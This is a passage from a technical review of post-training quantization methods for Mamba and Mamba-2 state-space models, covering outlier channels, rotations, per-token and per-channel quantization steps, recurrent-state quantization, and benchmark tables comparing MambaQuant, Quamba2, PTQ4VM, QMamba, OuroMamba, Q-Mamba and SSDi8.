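With 4-bit weights, MambaQuant's advantage over QuaRot is large in the small Vim models but mostly disappears in the language models. The two methods tie at 58.5% on Mamba-2.8b, and MambaQuant leads by 0.5 points on both the 370m and 1.4b models. On a mid-sized Mamba-ND model, QuaRot is ahead by 0.1 points. MambaQuant still scores 3.7 to 9 points below the original language models, so evening out the channels does not eliminate the accuracy loss from 4-bit weights.

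MambaQuant loses 0.1 points on Mamba 2.8B at W8A8 and Quamba loses 0.8, but there is no direct comparison of the two. Quamba uses faster static steps, and Chiang and colleagues tested it on a different set of tasks. On the same model, QuaRot loses 0.7 points in Chiang and colleagues' version, which also rotates the scan input, and 2.9 in Xu and colleagues' version.

Xu and colleagues added the remedies one at a time to see how much each contributed. In the table, "KLT" means a rotation onto the principal components followed by a Hadamard rotation.

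| Rotation merged into weights | Treatment during inference | Vim-T, W8A8 | Vim-T, W4A8 | 790m, W8A8 | 790m, W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32.4 | 25.0 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| Hadamard | None | 33.9 | 25.1 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
| KLT | None | 47.7 | 38.9 | 51.3 | 42.3 |
| KLT | Hadamard | 69.7 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 43.0 |
| KLT | Rescaling, then Hadamard | 77.8 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 45.8 |

In Vim-T at 8 bits, a merged Hadamard rotation raises accuracy by only 1.5 points, while the KLT version raises it by 15.3. The online steps add another 30 points. If the QuaRot baseline rotates the same tensors, replacing its merged rotations with the KLT version raises accuracy from 57.4% to 69.7%, and rescaling then raises it to 77.8%.

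The evidence is much weaker for the language model, Mamba-790m. At 8 bits, the KLT gains only half a point over the Hadamard matrix. Xu and colleagues' results for the same settings differ by about that much between two experiments. Plain rounding scores 44.9% in one and 44.2% in the other, and the full method scores 53.8% and 53.3%. The gain from rescaling is 1.5 points. The evidence that a Hadamard rotation leaves important unevenness in the residual stream therefore comes mainly from a small vision model.

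The measured rounding errors support the diagnosis more directly. For the input of the gate projection at 4 bits, Xu and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.0051 without rotation, 0.0033 with a Hadamard matrix and 0.0016 with the KLT. At the output projection, a Hadamard rotation alone reduces the error by only about a fifth, from 0.0037 to 0.0030, and adding rescaling lowers it to 0.0017.

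### Large values between the state and the output projection

To compare Mamba with a transformer, Xu and colleagues ran 96 ImageNet images through Vim-B and ViT-B, a vision transformer. They recorded the three largest channel maxima in the inputs to each operation in the last block. The table gives the Vim-B results, with the paper's labels replaced by tensor names.

| Tensor in Vim-B | Largest | Second | Third | Largest channel variance |
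|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the block's first projection | 49.3 | 48.8 | 38.9 | 230.8 |
| Input to the convolution | 48.2 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 41.3 |
| Scan input x | 15.1 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Low-rank vector δ | 14.9 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| Recurrent state h | 75.2 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 20.8 |
| Readout vector C | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Gated output g | 1,371.6 | 1,064.3 | 930.3 | 8,854.9 |

In ViT-B, the largest value at the input to the attention output projection was 11.6, less than a hundredth of Vim-B's 1,371.6. The largest input to the second feed-forward matrix, which may be a fairer comparison, was 17.3. The difference between these two models is far too large to depend on the choice of transformer layer.

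Two channels of δ also stand out from the third. Pierro and Abreu's criterion could have missed such a pair in Mamba-130m.

Even at the output projection, the largest values are rare. The highest channel variance there corresponds to a standard deviation of 94, so if the channel means are close to zero, a value of 1,371.6 is more than 14 standard deviations from the mean. That value therefore reflects a spike at certain tokens at least as much as a consistently large channel.

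The largest value grows 18-fold between the recurrent state and the output projection. In between, the state is multiplied by C in the readout, and the result is multiplied by the gate SiLU(z).

The gate is an obvious candidate because it multiplies two numbers that can both be large. A scan output of 30 and a gate of 46 would give 1,380, and neither factor would be unusual for this block. Xu and colleagues did not record z, but the projection that produces it also produces the input to the convolution, which reaches 48.2.

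The readout could also be responsible. The largest state entry times the largest entry of C is 639, and the readout sums 16 such products, so three near that maximum would exceed 1,371.6 before the gate. Vim also combines a forward and a backward scan, which could increase the total further. The table omits the scan output y, so it is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Recording y and SiLU(z) at the tokens where g is largest would be enough.

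Research on transformers gives the gate explanation some support. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, found extreme values in gated feed-forward layers, mainly the early and late ones, and at only a couple of tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how they arise in Llama 2 7B. At the affected tokens, SiLU changes its input very little, so the layer in effect multiplies two linear functions of the same vector. Doubling the vector's component along a particular direction then quadruples the output.

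This account does not fit all models equally well. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the vectors before and after SiLU in six transformers. SiLU left the vector approximately unchanged only in LLaMA-2-7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23, and SiLU shrank the vector to 16% of its length. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found spikes in a small transformer whose feed-forward layers have no gate, so a gate is not necessary for them.

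Mamba has more opportunities for this kind of growth than a gated feed-forward layer. The current token's contribution to g through the state is Δ_i (Σ_n C_n B_n) x_i SiLU(z_i), a product of five quantities (Δ, B, C, x and the gate) that all depend on the same input. Where SiLU and softplus are close to linear, the product can grow as fast as the fifth power of the input's component in a given direction. This follows from the equations, but nobody has shown that it happens at the outlier tokens of Vim-B.

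The input to the output projection has remained difficult to quantize in later models. *SSDi8* (2026), a method for Mamba-2, found the largest quantization error at this projection. The developers of a family of hybrid models describe a related problem in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). They considered rounding the projection's input to a 4-bit floating-point format that uses a separate scale for each block of values. This would have turned 27.6% of the values into zero, because they were below 1/24 of their block's maximum. The developers kept the input at higher precision instead, and name rotation as another possible solution.

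### Does the scan amplify outliers?

Xu and colleagues also argue that the parallel scan makes Mamba hard to quantize because it repeatedly multiplies a fixed matrix by itself, which amplifies channels with large values and shrinks those with small ones. Their plots for Vim-T show larger differences between channels in the state than in the values that enter it, Δ_t B_t x_t. *FEMBA on the Edge* (2026), a study of a Mamba model for brain recordings, repeats the claim that the scan amplifies outliers.

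The decay factor exp(Δ_t A) is always below 1, so repeated multiplication by it cannot make values grow. Each factor depends on the entry's decay rate and step size, not on the size of the value being multiplied, so the factors do not favour channels that are already large. The factors also change with the input, because Δ_t does. Computing in parallel changes only the order of the calculation, so apart from rounding the result is the same as computing one token at a time.

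Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon proved this property in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2024), seven months before MambaQuant. They showed that the recurrence's largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which a small difference between two states grows, is never positive. The proof uses the fact that Mamba stores the logarithm of −A, so training cannot make A positive.

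*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) points out that this theorem treats Δ, B and C as fixed. Like Quamba's error bound, the theorem therefore leaves out the effect of rounding x on these parameters. The claim about repeated multiplication is still wrong, because the factor stays below 1 for any positive Δ.

The state can still become much larger than any single contribution to it, because the scan adds up contributions from many tokens. If x, B and Δ are constant, the state approaches

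h = Δ B x (1 + a + a² + …) = Δ B x / (1 − a), with a = exp(−Δ|A|)

The table shows the result for Δ = 0.01 and B = x = 1, with Mamba's slowest and fastest decay rates at the start of training. In the last row, x is randomly 1 or −1 at each token.

| | A = −1 | A = −16 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay factor per token | 0.990 | 0.852 |
| Contribution of one token | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| State after a long constant input | 1.005 | 0.068 |
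| Typical state with random signs | 0.071 | 0.019 |

For A = −1, a constant input makes the state about 100 times larger than one token's contribution. This could produce the pattern in Xu and colleagues' plots without any growth by multiplication. Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline, because the state is only 0.5% larger than Bx, which leaves out the small factor Δ.

Accumulation can also make the state more uneven. With the same constant input, the slow entry ends up 15 times larger than the fast one. For A = −1, inputs that keep the same sign build up 14 times as much as inputs that fluctuate. Since x comes from a SiLU function, its large values are always positive, so they can build up over many tokens if B also keeps its sign.

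The Vim-B measurements suggest that this accumulation contributes less to the problem than the steps after it. The largest state entry is 5 times the largest scan input, although B and Δ also affect that ratio. The largest gated output is 18 times the largest state entry.

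## Vision models: outliers by channel, token and time step, December 2024 to 2026

From December 2024, several groups examined whether large values stay in the same channels in vision models, and their findings seem to conflict. Methods that rescale or clip particular channels only work if the locations of the large values can be predicted, whereas a Hadamard rotation spreads out a large value in whichever channel it appears.

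Vision versions of Mamba split an image into patches and process them in sequence, with each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. "Token position" and "time step" both refer to a patch's place in this sequence. The number and order of patches are fixed, so a given position always covers the same part of the image, a correspondence that language models lack.

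Most of the studies use Vim or VMamba. Vim scans the image patches in both directions and adds a class token, which it uses to predict the image's label. VMamba scans in four directions and has no class token or gate.

### The same channels in every image

In *PTQ4VM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the input activations of a late output projection in Vim-Ti, the smallest Vim model, for images from three categories, and found the large values in the same few channels each time. They report the same pattern in all the vision models they examined, but do not report how many channels were involved or how closely the sets of channels matched.

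Activation sizes also varied across token positions, especially in the middle and later blocks. Some positions, such as 97, had similar activations for every image, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the fixed order in which the model reads tokens. The class token may be the cause at position 97, because Vim places it in the middle of the sequence, at or next to that position.

The class token's values are much smaller than the patch tokens'. With a single quantization step sized for the patches, W8A8 reduced Vim-Ti's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 57.8%. Keeping only the class token in 16 bits raised it to 73.6%. Using SmoothQuant instead raised it to 74.7%, even though SmoothQuant operates on channels rather than tokens, probably because it also makes the step smaller relative to the class token's values.

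About 98% of the activations were in a narrow range, but the tails extended beyond 10,000 in the Vim family and beyond 20,000 in Vim-B. Xu and colleagues later found a maximum of 1,371.6 in Vim-B, but they examined only the last block. VMamba's values were far smaller, which Cho and colleagues link to its lack of a gate. This is consistent with the gate producing Vim's largest values, but the two models also differ in other ways.

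### A quantization step for each token position

Because the sequence length is fixed, Cho and colleagues can give each token position its own quantization step, measured in advance on 256 images. Like other per-token steps, these allow fast integer arithmetic, and the program doesn't have to find each token's maximum during inference. VMamba-B processed a batch of 32 images in 90 milliseconds at W4A4 with these steps, 115 at W4A4 with steps measured during inference, and 165 without quantization.

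Since per-token steps do not help with outlier channels, PTQ4VM combines them with SmoothQuant's channel factors and tunes both in three stages:

1. It calculates the channel factors as SmoothQuant does.
2. It searches for the steps that minimize the squared rounding error. These can be smaller than the maximum requires, in which case the largest values are clipped.
3. It adjusts the factors and steps by gradient descent, block by block, so that each quantized block's output points in nearly the same direction as the original.

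The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | W8A8, plain | W8A8, SmoothQuant | W8A8, PTQ4VM | W4A4, SmoothQuant | W4A4, PTQ4VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-Ti | 76.1 | 57.8 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 0.1 | 56.4 |
| Vim-B | 81.9 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 55.6 |
| VMamba-T | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 1.7 | 80.6 |
| VMamba-B | 83.9 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 1.2 | 82.8 |

The steps for token positions help most at 6 bits, where adding them to SmoothQuant raised Vim-Ti's accuracy from 54.5% to 71.6%. At 4 bits they raised it only from 0.1% to 5.4%. Adding clipping then raised it to 46.4%, and the gradient descent raised it further to 56.4%.

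Cho and colleagues also compared their fixed steps with steps measured during inference. At 4 bits, VMamba-S scored 82.3% with fixed steps and 82.4% with measured ones, so a token's position predicts its range almost perfectly. For Vim-S, the scores were 69.6% and 72.6%, which suggests that part of the variation between tokens depends on the image.

### Decay factors near 1 and a state with a changing range

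PTQ4VM leaves the selective scan in 16 bits. When Cho and colleagues quantized only the recurrent state to 8 bits, Vim-Ti's accuracy fell to 6.8%. In *QMamba*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by quantizing six of the scan's tensors to 4 bits, one at a time. In Vim-S, which scores 81.6% unquantized, quantizing the state lowered accuracy by 62.2 points, and quantizing the decay factor exp(ΔA) lowered it by 66.8. Quantizing x, B, C or Δ had little effect. In Quamba's results for language models, by contrast, rounding the scan input x did great damage even at 8 bits.

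The decay factor is hard to quantize even though it has no large values. It always lies between 0 and 1, and most of its values are close to 1, where small differences determine how long the state retains information. A 4-bit grid spaced evenly from 0 to 1 has a step of 1/15, so it rounds a decay of 0.99 to 1. Over 100 tokens, a decay of 0.99 would shrink an entry of the state to 37% of its original size, but the rounded decay leaves it unchanged.

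Li and colleagues instead quantize the distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale:

q = round(−log₂(1 − a)), read back as 1 − 2^(−q)

where a is the decay factor. For a = 0.99 this gives q = 7 and a value of 0.992, which leaves 46% after 100 tokens. The grid is coarser far from 1, where a decay of 0.6 reads back as 0.5. QMamba uses it only in layers whose median decay exceeds 0.9. It also makes the multiplication cheap, because (1 − 2^(−q))h is h minus a copy of h shifted right by q bits.

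The range of the decay factor stayed about the same throughout the scan, but the range of the state changed. In the Vim layer that Li and colleagues plotted, the state's range was much wider at time step 120 than at time step 30. They therefore divide the sequence into groups of ten time steps and use a separate quantization step size for the state in each group.

With 6-bit weights and 4-bit activations, Vim-S scored 24.9% with QDrop, an earlier general-purpose method. The logarithmic grid alone raised this to 38.3%, the grouping alone to 26.3%, and both together to 45.9%. The gains were smaller in larger models, where both together raised Vim-B from 62.4% to 65.3%.

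Smaller groups were not always better. Vim-B scored 63.8% with one scan step per group, 65.3% with ten and 64.5% with fifty. Very short groups may fit the sample images too closely. QMamba's plots show the range of the whole state at each step, so they do not show whether the same inner channels stay large.

### Outlier channels that change during the scan

*OuroMamba* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that outlier channels change across time steps. For the third layer of Vim-T, it plots the decay factor exp(ΔA) and the input factor ΔB, which multiplies x before it enters the state. The outlier channels at step 0 were largely different from those at step 130. The paper contrasts this with vision transformers, where earlier studies had found fixed outlier channels.

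Their method looks for outliers while the model runs. Beforehand, it determines a normal range for each time step and one threshold for outliers. It uses 128 synthetic images for this, made by optimizing random noise, so it needs no real training data. During inference it does the following at each step:

1. It measures the largest value among the channels that are not yet on a list of outliers.
2. If this value exceeds the normal range, it checks those channels and adds any that reach the threshold to the list.
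3. It stores the listed channels in 8 bits, each with its own quantization step, and the others in 4 bits with a shared one.
4. It multiplies the two groups by the weights separately and adds the results.

The program empties the list every ten steps. Without these resets, so many channels accumulated that the quantized model ran slower than the 16-bit original. This accumulation is better evidence that the outlier channels change over time than the plots of two time steps, because a list of fixed outliers would stop growing early. But a channel stays on the list after a single large value, so occasional spikes could also lengthen it.

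Ramachandran and colleagues report that 1.3% of channels in Vim-B and 4.3% in VMamba-B were outliers. They give these rates when discussing running time and do not specify the tensor. If the rates refer to inner channels, about 20 of Vim-B's 1,536 were outliers. VMamba-B has the higher rate even though Cho and colleagues found much smaller values in its family. These findings are compatible because the rate depends on each model's threshold and does not measure outlier size.

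The next table compares W4A4 accuracy in percent. PTQ4VM has two rows because the two papers report different results for it.

| Method | Vim-S | Vim-B | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMamba, as reported by Ramachandran and colleagues | 33.6 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| PTQ4VM, as reported by Ramachandran and colleagues | 69.6 | 55.6 | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| PTQ4VM, as reported by Cho and colleagues | 69.6 | 55.6 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
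| OuroMamba | 75.9 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 78.9 |

OuroMamba is clearly ahead on the Vim models, but on VMamba it scores below PTQ4VM's original results. OuroMamba's task is harder, because it also quantizes the scan, which PTQ4VM leaves in 16 bits. The Vim-S comparison is also inexact, because the unquantized model scores 81.6% in one paper and 80.5% in the other.

Ramachandran and colleagues report no test of storing a fixed set of channels in 8 bits, which might achieve much of the same gain. These results therefore do not show how much of the gain comes from detecting outliers during inference.

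### Do fixed and changing channels conflict?

The two findings concern different tensors and different comparisons:

| Study | Tensor shown | Compared across | Large channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Input to the output projection, late in Vim-Ti | Images | The same |
| Ramachandran and colleagues | Decay and input factors, layer 3 of Vim-T | Time steps | Different |

The channels change in the second case because Mamba computes the step size Δ from the current token. The input factor for channel i and state entry n at step t is Δ_{t,i} B_{t,n}. All channels share B, so the channels with the largest Δ have the largest input factors. Computing Δ from the token lets each channel take in some tokens and ignore others. The model would be making little use of this ability if the ranking of the channels by Δ never changed.

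The decay factor also depends on the token through Δ, but it can't have outliers in the usual sense because it never exceeds 1. If its median is above 0.9, no value can exceed the median by more than about 11%. The marked channels in OuroMamba's plot may stand out from their neighbours, but they are not tens of times larger, as outliers at the output projection can be.

The two findings could both hold even within one tensor. Suppose that in every image, channel 12 is large at position 40 and channel 90 is large at position 130. The outlier channels would then be the same across images but change across time steps.

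Lyu, She and colleagues (2026), in *ViM-Q*, report that some channels at the output projection of the tiny Vim model's 22nd layer are persistently large, while the tokens with extreme values change with the image. They handle the channels with SmoothQuant's factors and the tokens with quantization steps measured during inference. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the model scored 74.2%. This supports the view that the large channels at the output projection are largely fixed and that mainly the size of each token changes.

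A measure from research on transformers could settle the question. *VAR-Q* (2026) studies transformers that generate images. It defines outliers as the largest 1% of channels for one prompt, then calculates the fraction that remain outliers for all ten prompts tested. The fraction was 0.53 to 0.62 for attention keys but only 0.07 to 0.14 for attention values, so two tensors in the same layer can differ greatly. For Mamba, one could calculate this fraction across images at a fixed position, and across positions within an image. None of the Vim studies reports either number.

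### Clipping each channel in VSSD

In *Channel-Wise and Token-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Visual State Space Duality*, Lim and Yim (September 2026) found both patterns in VSSD, another type of vision model. VSSD builds on Mamba-2's state-space formulation but lets each patch draw on the whole image instead of only the patches before it. In the layers Lim and Yim plotted, extreme values were concentrated in a few channels and a few token positions.

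Almost all of the loss from quantizing VSSD-Tiny comes from the activations, at least in the linear layers, which were the only ones that were quantized. The model scores 83.7% unquantized, 83.0% with 4-bit weights and 32-bit activations (W4A32), and 2.4% with 32-bit weights and 4-bit activations (W32A4).

Their method gives each input channel a lower and an upper limit, and clips values outside them. It learns these limits from 256 images by comparing the layer's output Y with its quantized version Y′ at each token:

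error = ‖Y − Y′‖² / ‖Y‖²

Dividing by ‖Y‖² prevents the largest tokens from dominating the average. After clipping, the whole layer shares one quantization step, so the method avoids inefficient per-channel steps. The table gives W4A4 accuracy in percent.

| Treatment of activations | VSSD-Tiny | VSSD-Small | VSSD-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| SmoothQuant | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
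| One percentile limit for all channels | 10.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed limits for each channel | 32.2 | 17.9 | 60.7 |
| PTQ4VM | 81.0 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Learned limits for each channel | 81.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

Clipping thus works here without any rotation, although unlike a rotation it discards whatever exceeds the limit. The shared step can shrink only if every channel fits into a narrower range, so the learned limits must cut the largest values considerably. VSSD remains accurate, which suggests that its accuracy depends on those values being large but not on their exact size.

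However, the clipping limits have to suit each channel. At 8 bits, VSSD-Tiny's accuracy was 83.4% without clipping, 79.5% with a single percentile limit and 83.6% with learned limits. A single limit also did not help in the earlier test on the transformer BERT.

Clipping by channel also depends on outliers staying concentrated in individual channels. A Hadamard rotation would spread each outlier over all the channels, so no limit on a single channel could remove it.

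Lim and Yim did not test a rotation, so their results do not show that clipping is better than rotation. PTQ4VM, which also clips and does not rotate, comes within a point of their method at W4A4. The difference is much larger with 4-bit weights and 3-bit activations, where VSSD-Base scored 76.9% with their learned limits and 5.5% with PTQ4VM.

### High-norm background tokens and registers

Research unrelated to quantization had found unusually large tokens in Vim by May 2024. In *Mamba-R*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the norm, or length, of each token's vector and found that many tokens in plain background areas had very large norms. The average norm of these outlier tokens rose from below 100 in early layers to over 4,000 by the 23rd. They appeared even in the tiny model and grew with model size.

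High-norm tokens carry information about the whole image. When Wang and colleagues predicted the label from only the 5% of Vim-B's tokens with the largest norms, accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 81.1% from the average of all patches and 79.3% from the low-norm tokens. The model seems to store global information in patches with little content of their own.

Darcet and colleagues had found similar tokens in vision transformers and added registers, extra learned tokens that do not depend on the image and can hold such information instead. In Mamba-R, Wang and colleagues spread twelve registers evenly through the sequence and predicted the label from them. This reduced the number of high-norm tokens and raised the base model's accuracy from 81.8% to 82.9%. Placing all the registers at the start gave only 82.1%, probably because a recurrent model passes information along the sequence.

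The scan may not be the cause of these tokens. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) found high-norm background tokens in VMamba too, and the tokens still appeared when they retrained the model without the scan. But VMamba's norms varied smoothly, with no separate group of outliers, and the tokens with the largest norms were not the most useful for classification, so the mechanism may differ from Vim's.

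Nobody appears to have linked these tokens to the outlier channels. Wang and colleagues report the tokens' norms but not the values of individual channels, and a token can have a large norm without an outlier channel. In a model with 768 residual channels, a norm of 4,000 could come from a single outlier channel at 4,000 or from every channel at about 144.

Very large gated outputs at certain patches could produce tokens with large norms, because the output projection adds its result to the residual stream. Both the norms and the differences between tokens at the output projection grow in later blocks, which is consistent with this explanation. Normalization removes a token's overall size before the next input projection, but a single dominant channel would still stand out.

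The connection between high-norm tokens and quantization loss is better established in vision transformers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that extreme single values occur at different patches in different images, but at one fixed register in a model that has registers. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows that tokens with such values affect quantization. For DINOv2-B/14, giving outlier tokens their own quantization steps raised accuracy from 19.20% to 76.58%, compared with 83.26% at full precision. The same experiment on Vim, with and without registers, would show how much of its quantization loss comes from high-norm tokens.

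## Mamba-2 and the recurrent state, 2025 to 2026

In 2025, quantization researchers turned to Mamba-2, in which all channels of a head share one decay factor. They also began to quantize the recurrent state of language models, which most earlier methods had kept at 16 or 32 bits.

### Sorting channels before the scan

When Chiang and colleagues applied their first method, Quamba, to a 2.7B Mamba-2 model at W8A8, average accuracy fell by 7.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for a 2.8B Mamba-1 model. Their follow-up, Quamba2, still rotates the gated output, but it quantizes the scan input x with several step sizes instead of clipping it.

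Quamba2 relies on two observations. First, the scan is defined to process each inner channel separately, so channel i of the output corresponds to channel i of x. Second, Chiang and colleagues measured x in the last block of Mamba2-8B and found that the same channels were large at different tokens and in different texts. When they sorted the channels by maximum value on sample text, x stayed sorted on new text. The large entries of B and C also stayed in the same places.

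The method prepares x as follows:

1. It records each channel's maximum on 512 sentences from the Pile.
2. It clusters heads with similar maxima into four groups.
3. Within each group of heads, it clusters the channels into four groups, which makes 16 in total.
4. It gives each of the 16 groups its own fixed 8-bit step.

Giving each channel its own quantization step size is inefficient in a linear layer, which sums over input channels, but not in the Mamba-2 scan, which never sums over inner channels. When B, C and Δ are fixed, the output of channel i is proportional to its input x_i, so the program can multiply by that channel's step size outside the sum.

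B and C need a different grouping because the readout sums over state entries. Mamba2-8B has eight pairs of B and C vectors with 128 entries each, and each pair serves its own set of heads. Quamba2 gives each vector one quantization step, so the step is constant within the sum. The vectors' ranges differ considerably. The sixth B vector had large values, while the seventh B and C vectors barely varied.

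Quamba2 reorders the weights before inference so that the channels of a group are next to each other. Reordering is possible where a rotation is not, because it moves channels without mixing them, so each channel keeps its own filter, decay and gate. In Mamba-2 the channels of a head have to stay together, so the reordering can move whole heads and rearrange the channels within each head.

Reordering helps only because each group has its own quantization step. Suppose four channels have maxima of 8, 0.5, 6 and 0.4, and each pair of neighbours shares a step. Both pairs contain a large channel, so the 8-bit steps are 8/127 and 6/127. After sorting, the two small channels share a step of 0.5/127, which is 12 to 16 times smaller than before.

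Chiang and colleagues tested their method's components on Mamba2-8B at W4A8. The original model scores 71.2% on LAMBADA. Without a rotation at the output projection, the quantized model failed. With the rotation it scored 53.8%, and using GPTQ to compensate for weight-rounding errors raised this to 55.1%. Adding one of the two groupings raised the score to 60.7%, and adding both raised it to 68.8%.

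This gain is also indirect evidence that the same channels stay large. Quamba2 fixes its quantization step sizes in advance, so if small channels often became large, it would clip them and lose accuracy. But Chiang and colleagues plot only the last block of one model and do not report how often the channel ranking changes. Ramachandran and colleagues had found changing outlier channels in a vision model, though in the decay and input factors, not in x.

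The table gives average accuracy in percent on six tasks.

| Method | Mamba-1 1.4B | Mamba-1 2.8B | Mamba-2 1.3B | Mamba-2 2.7B | Mamba-2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 59.7 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 63.8 | 70.7 |
| Quamba, W8A8 | 57.9 | 62.0 | 55.2 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Quamba2, W8A8 | 58.1 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 69.8 |
| Quamba2, W4A8 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| Quamba2, W4A16 | 58.5 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 63.3 | 69.8 |

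Quamba2 adds only 0.2 points on Mamba-1 at W8A8, a limitation Chen and Hemani also point out. It adds 3 to 6 points on Mamba-2. It also loses less accuracy than MambaQuant when weights are reduced to 4 bits. On a five-task average for the 2.8B Mamba-1 model, MambaQuant leads Quamba2 by 62.1% to 61.8% at W8A8 but trails it by 58.5% to 61.0% at W4A8.

Quantizing the weights to 4 bits shrinks the 8B model from 15.7 to 4.0 GB. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), it generates a token in 7.4 milliseconds on an A5000 graphics card, compared with 22.7 for the original.

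Losses are larger on harder tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 8B model fell from 47.0% to 41.2% at W4A8 and to 45.3% at W4A16. On SQuAD v2, where the model writes answers to questions about a passage, the score fell from 51.9 to 43.6 at W8A8 and 45.9 at W4A8, but only to 50.7 at W4A16. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits therefore causes little of the loss on this test.

Quamba2 also stores the recurrent state in 8 bits in its W8A8 and W4A8 versions. Chiang and colleagues conclude from the generation tests that the state is redundant enough to be stored this way. The evidence is weak because the scores of these versions fell the most, and their activations were also quantized to 8 bits, so the tests don't isolate the effect of quantizing the state.

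### Outlier channels and outlier entries in the state

Each text needs its own state, so the states become the largest item in memory when a server processes many texts at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Q-Mamba* that the states take up 79.6% of the memory used by Mamba2-2.7B with 8-bit weights and 128 texts.

In a plot of Mamba2-370M's state, with channels along one side and state entries along the other, some channels were large in every state entry, and some state entries were large in every channel. This pattern comes from the scan, in which each token adds the product B_n x_p to state entry n of channel p. For example, if x is (10, 1) across two channels and B is (8, 1) across two state entries, the four products are 80, 8, 10 and 1. If all four are quantized to 4 bits with a single step size of 80/7, the 8 and the 10 round to the same value and the 1 rounds to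 zero.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of this. If the block's input is Gaussian noise and the decay is constant, the variance of the state is approximately

Var(h_{n,p}) ∝ ‖w_p‖² ‖b_n‖²

where w_p and b_n are the weights that produce x_p and B_n. The proof drops a term, (w_p · b_n)², on the assumption that it is small. That term can never exceed the one they keep, so dropping it changes the variance by at most a factor of two. A larger gap is that the proof ignores the convolution and the SiLU that x and B pass through, and real inputs are not independent noise.

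Their method gives each channel a scale s_p and each state entry a scale t_n:

s_p = √(mean over n of |h_{n,p}|)

t_n = max over p of |h_{n,p}| / s_p

It divides h_{n,p} by s_p t_n to bring every value between −1 and 1, then rounds the result. A head with 64 channels and 128 state entries needs 192 scales for its 8,192 numbers.

Using the square root of the mean as the channel scale gave a perplexity of 25.73 on WikiText-2, while using the plain mean gave infinite perplexity. The plain mean would be the better scale if the state were exactly a product of two vectors, because it would completely remove the differences between channels. The result therefore implies that real states are not exact products, and Chen and colleagues found that the plain mean is too sensitive to the outliers.

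Chen and colleagues also retrain about 2% of the weights, mainly those that produce B, C and Δ, on 128 text samples (256 for the largest model). Rounding the state makes the recurrence nonlinear, so the usual parallel algorithm no longer applies. They approximate the effect of rounding by computing the exact states in parallel and rounding only the previous state at each token. This lowered the 370M model's perplexity from 25.73 to 21.92 in one experiment.

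The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 when only the state is quantized. The ordinary method uses one step per channel.

| Bits for the state | 370M, ordinary | 370M, Q-Mamba | 2.7B, ordinary | 2.7B, Q-Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.16 | | 9.06 | |
| 8 | 14.83 | 14.26 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 6 | 134.91 | 15.33 | 13.60 | 9.59 |
| 4 | 913.34 | 22.24 | 116.23 | 11.55 |

The outlier entries hardly matter in the larger model at 8 bits, but they make the ordinary method fail at 4 bits. With 8-bit weights and activations and a 4-bit state, Q-Mamba lowered the 2.7B model's average accuracy on six tasks from 58.6% to 56.5%. Memory use fell from 11.2 to 5.3 GB when the model processed 64 texts at once.

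The ordinary method still averaged 55.3% in the same setting, despite a perplexity of 365. Multiple-choice tasks with short texts may therefore be a poor test of a quantized state.

### Eight-bit arithmetic inside the scan

Quamba2 quantizes the scan's inputs but leaves most of the arithmetic inside the scan in floating point. The method in *SSDi8* keeps most of that arithmetic in 8 bits. Mamba-2 processes a long text in chunks, using matrix products within each chunk and passing the state from one chunk to the next.

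In a cumulative test on the 2.7B model at W4A8, using a single quantization step size per tensor reduced accuracy most in the scan. Quantizing the input projections lowered average accuracy from 63.8% to 63.6%. Adding the scan lowered it by another 5.2 points, to 58.4%, and adding the output projections lowered it by a further 3.8 points, to 54.6%.

Inside the scan, the ranges of x differ by up to a factor of five between heads. In the 8B model, perplexity was 7.42 with the scan in 16 bits. Using one quantization step for all of x and one for the state raised it to 11.97. Separate steps for heads alone gave 8.59, and separate steps for channels within a head alone gave 8.15. Separate steps along both axes brought perplexity back to 7.42. For B and C, a single step gave 7.59, so their unevenness mattered much less.

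*SSDi8* describes the values as fairly consistent across state entries, whereas Chen and colleagues found outlier entries. The two results are compatible because they come from models of very different sizes, and Chen and colleagues' figures show that differences between state entries do little harm at 8 bits.

One step of the method creates outliers deliberately. Within a chunk, the state is a sum over tokens in which a weight w_t combines the step size Δ_t with the decay up to the end of the chunk. The weight can go with either factor:

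Σ_t x_t (w_t B_t) = Σ_t (w_t x_t) B_t

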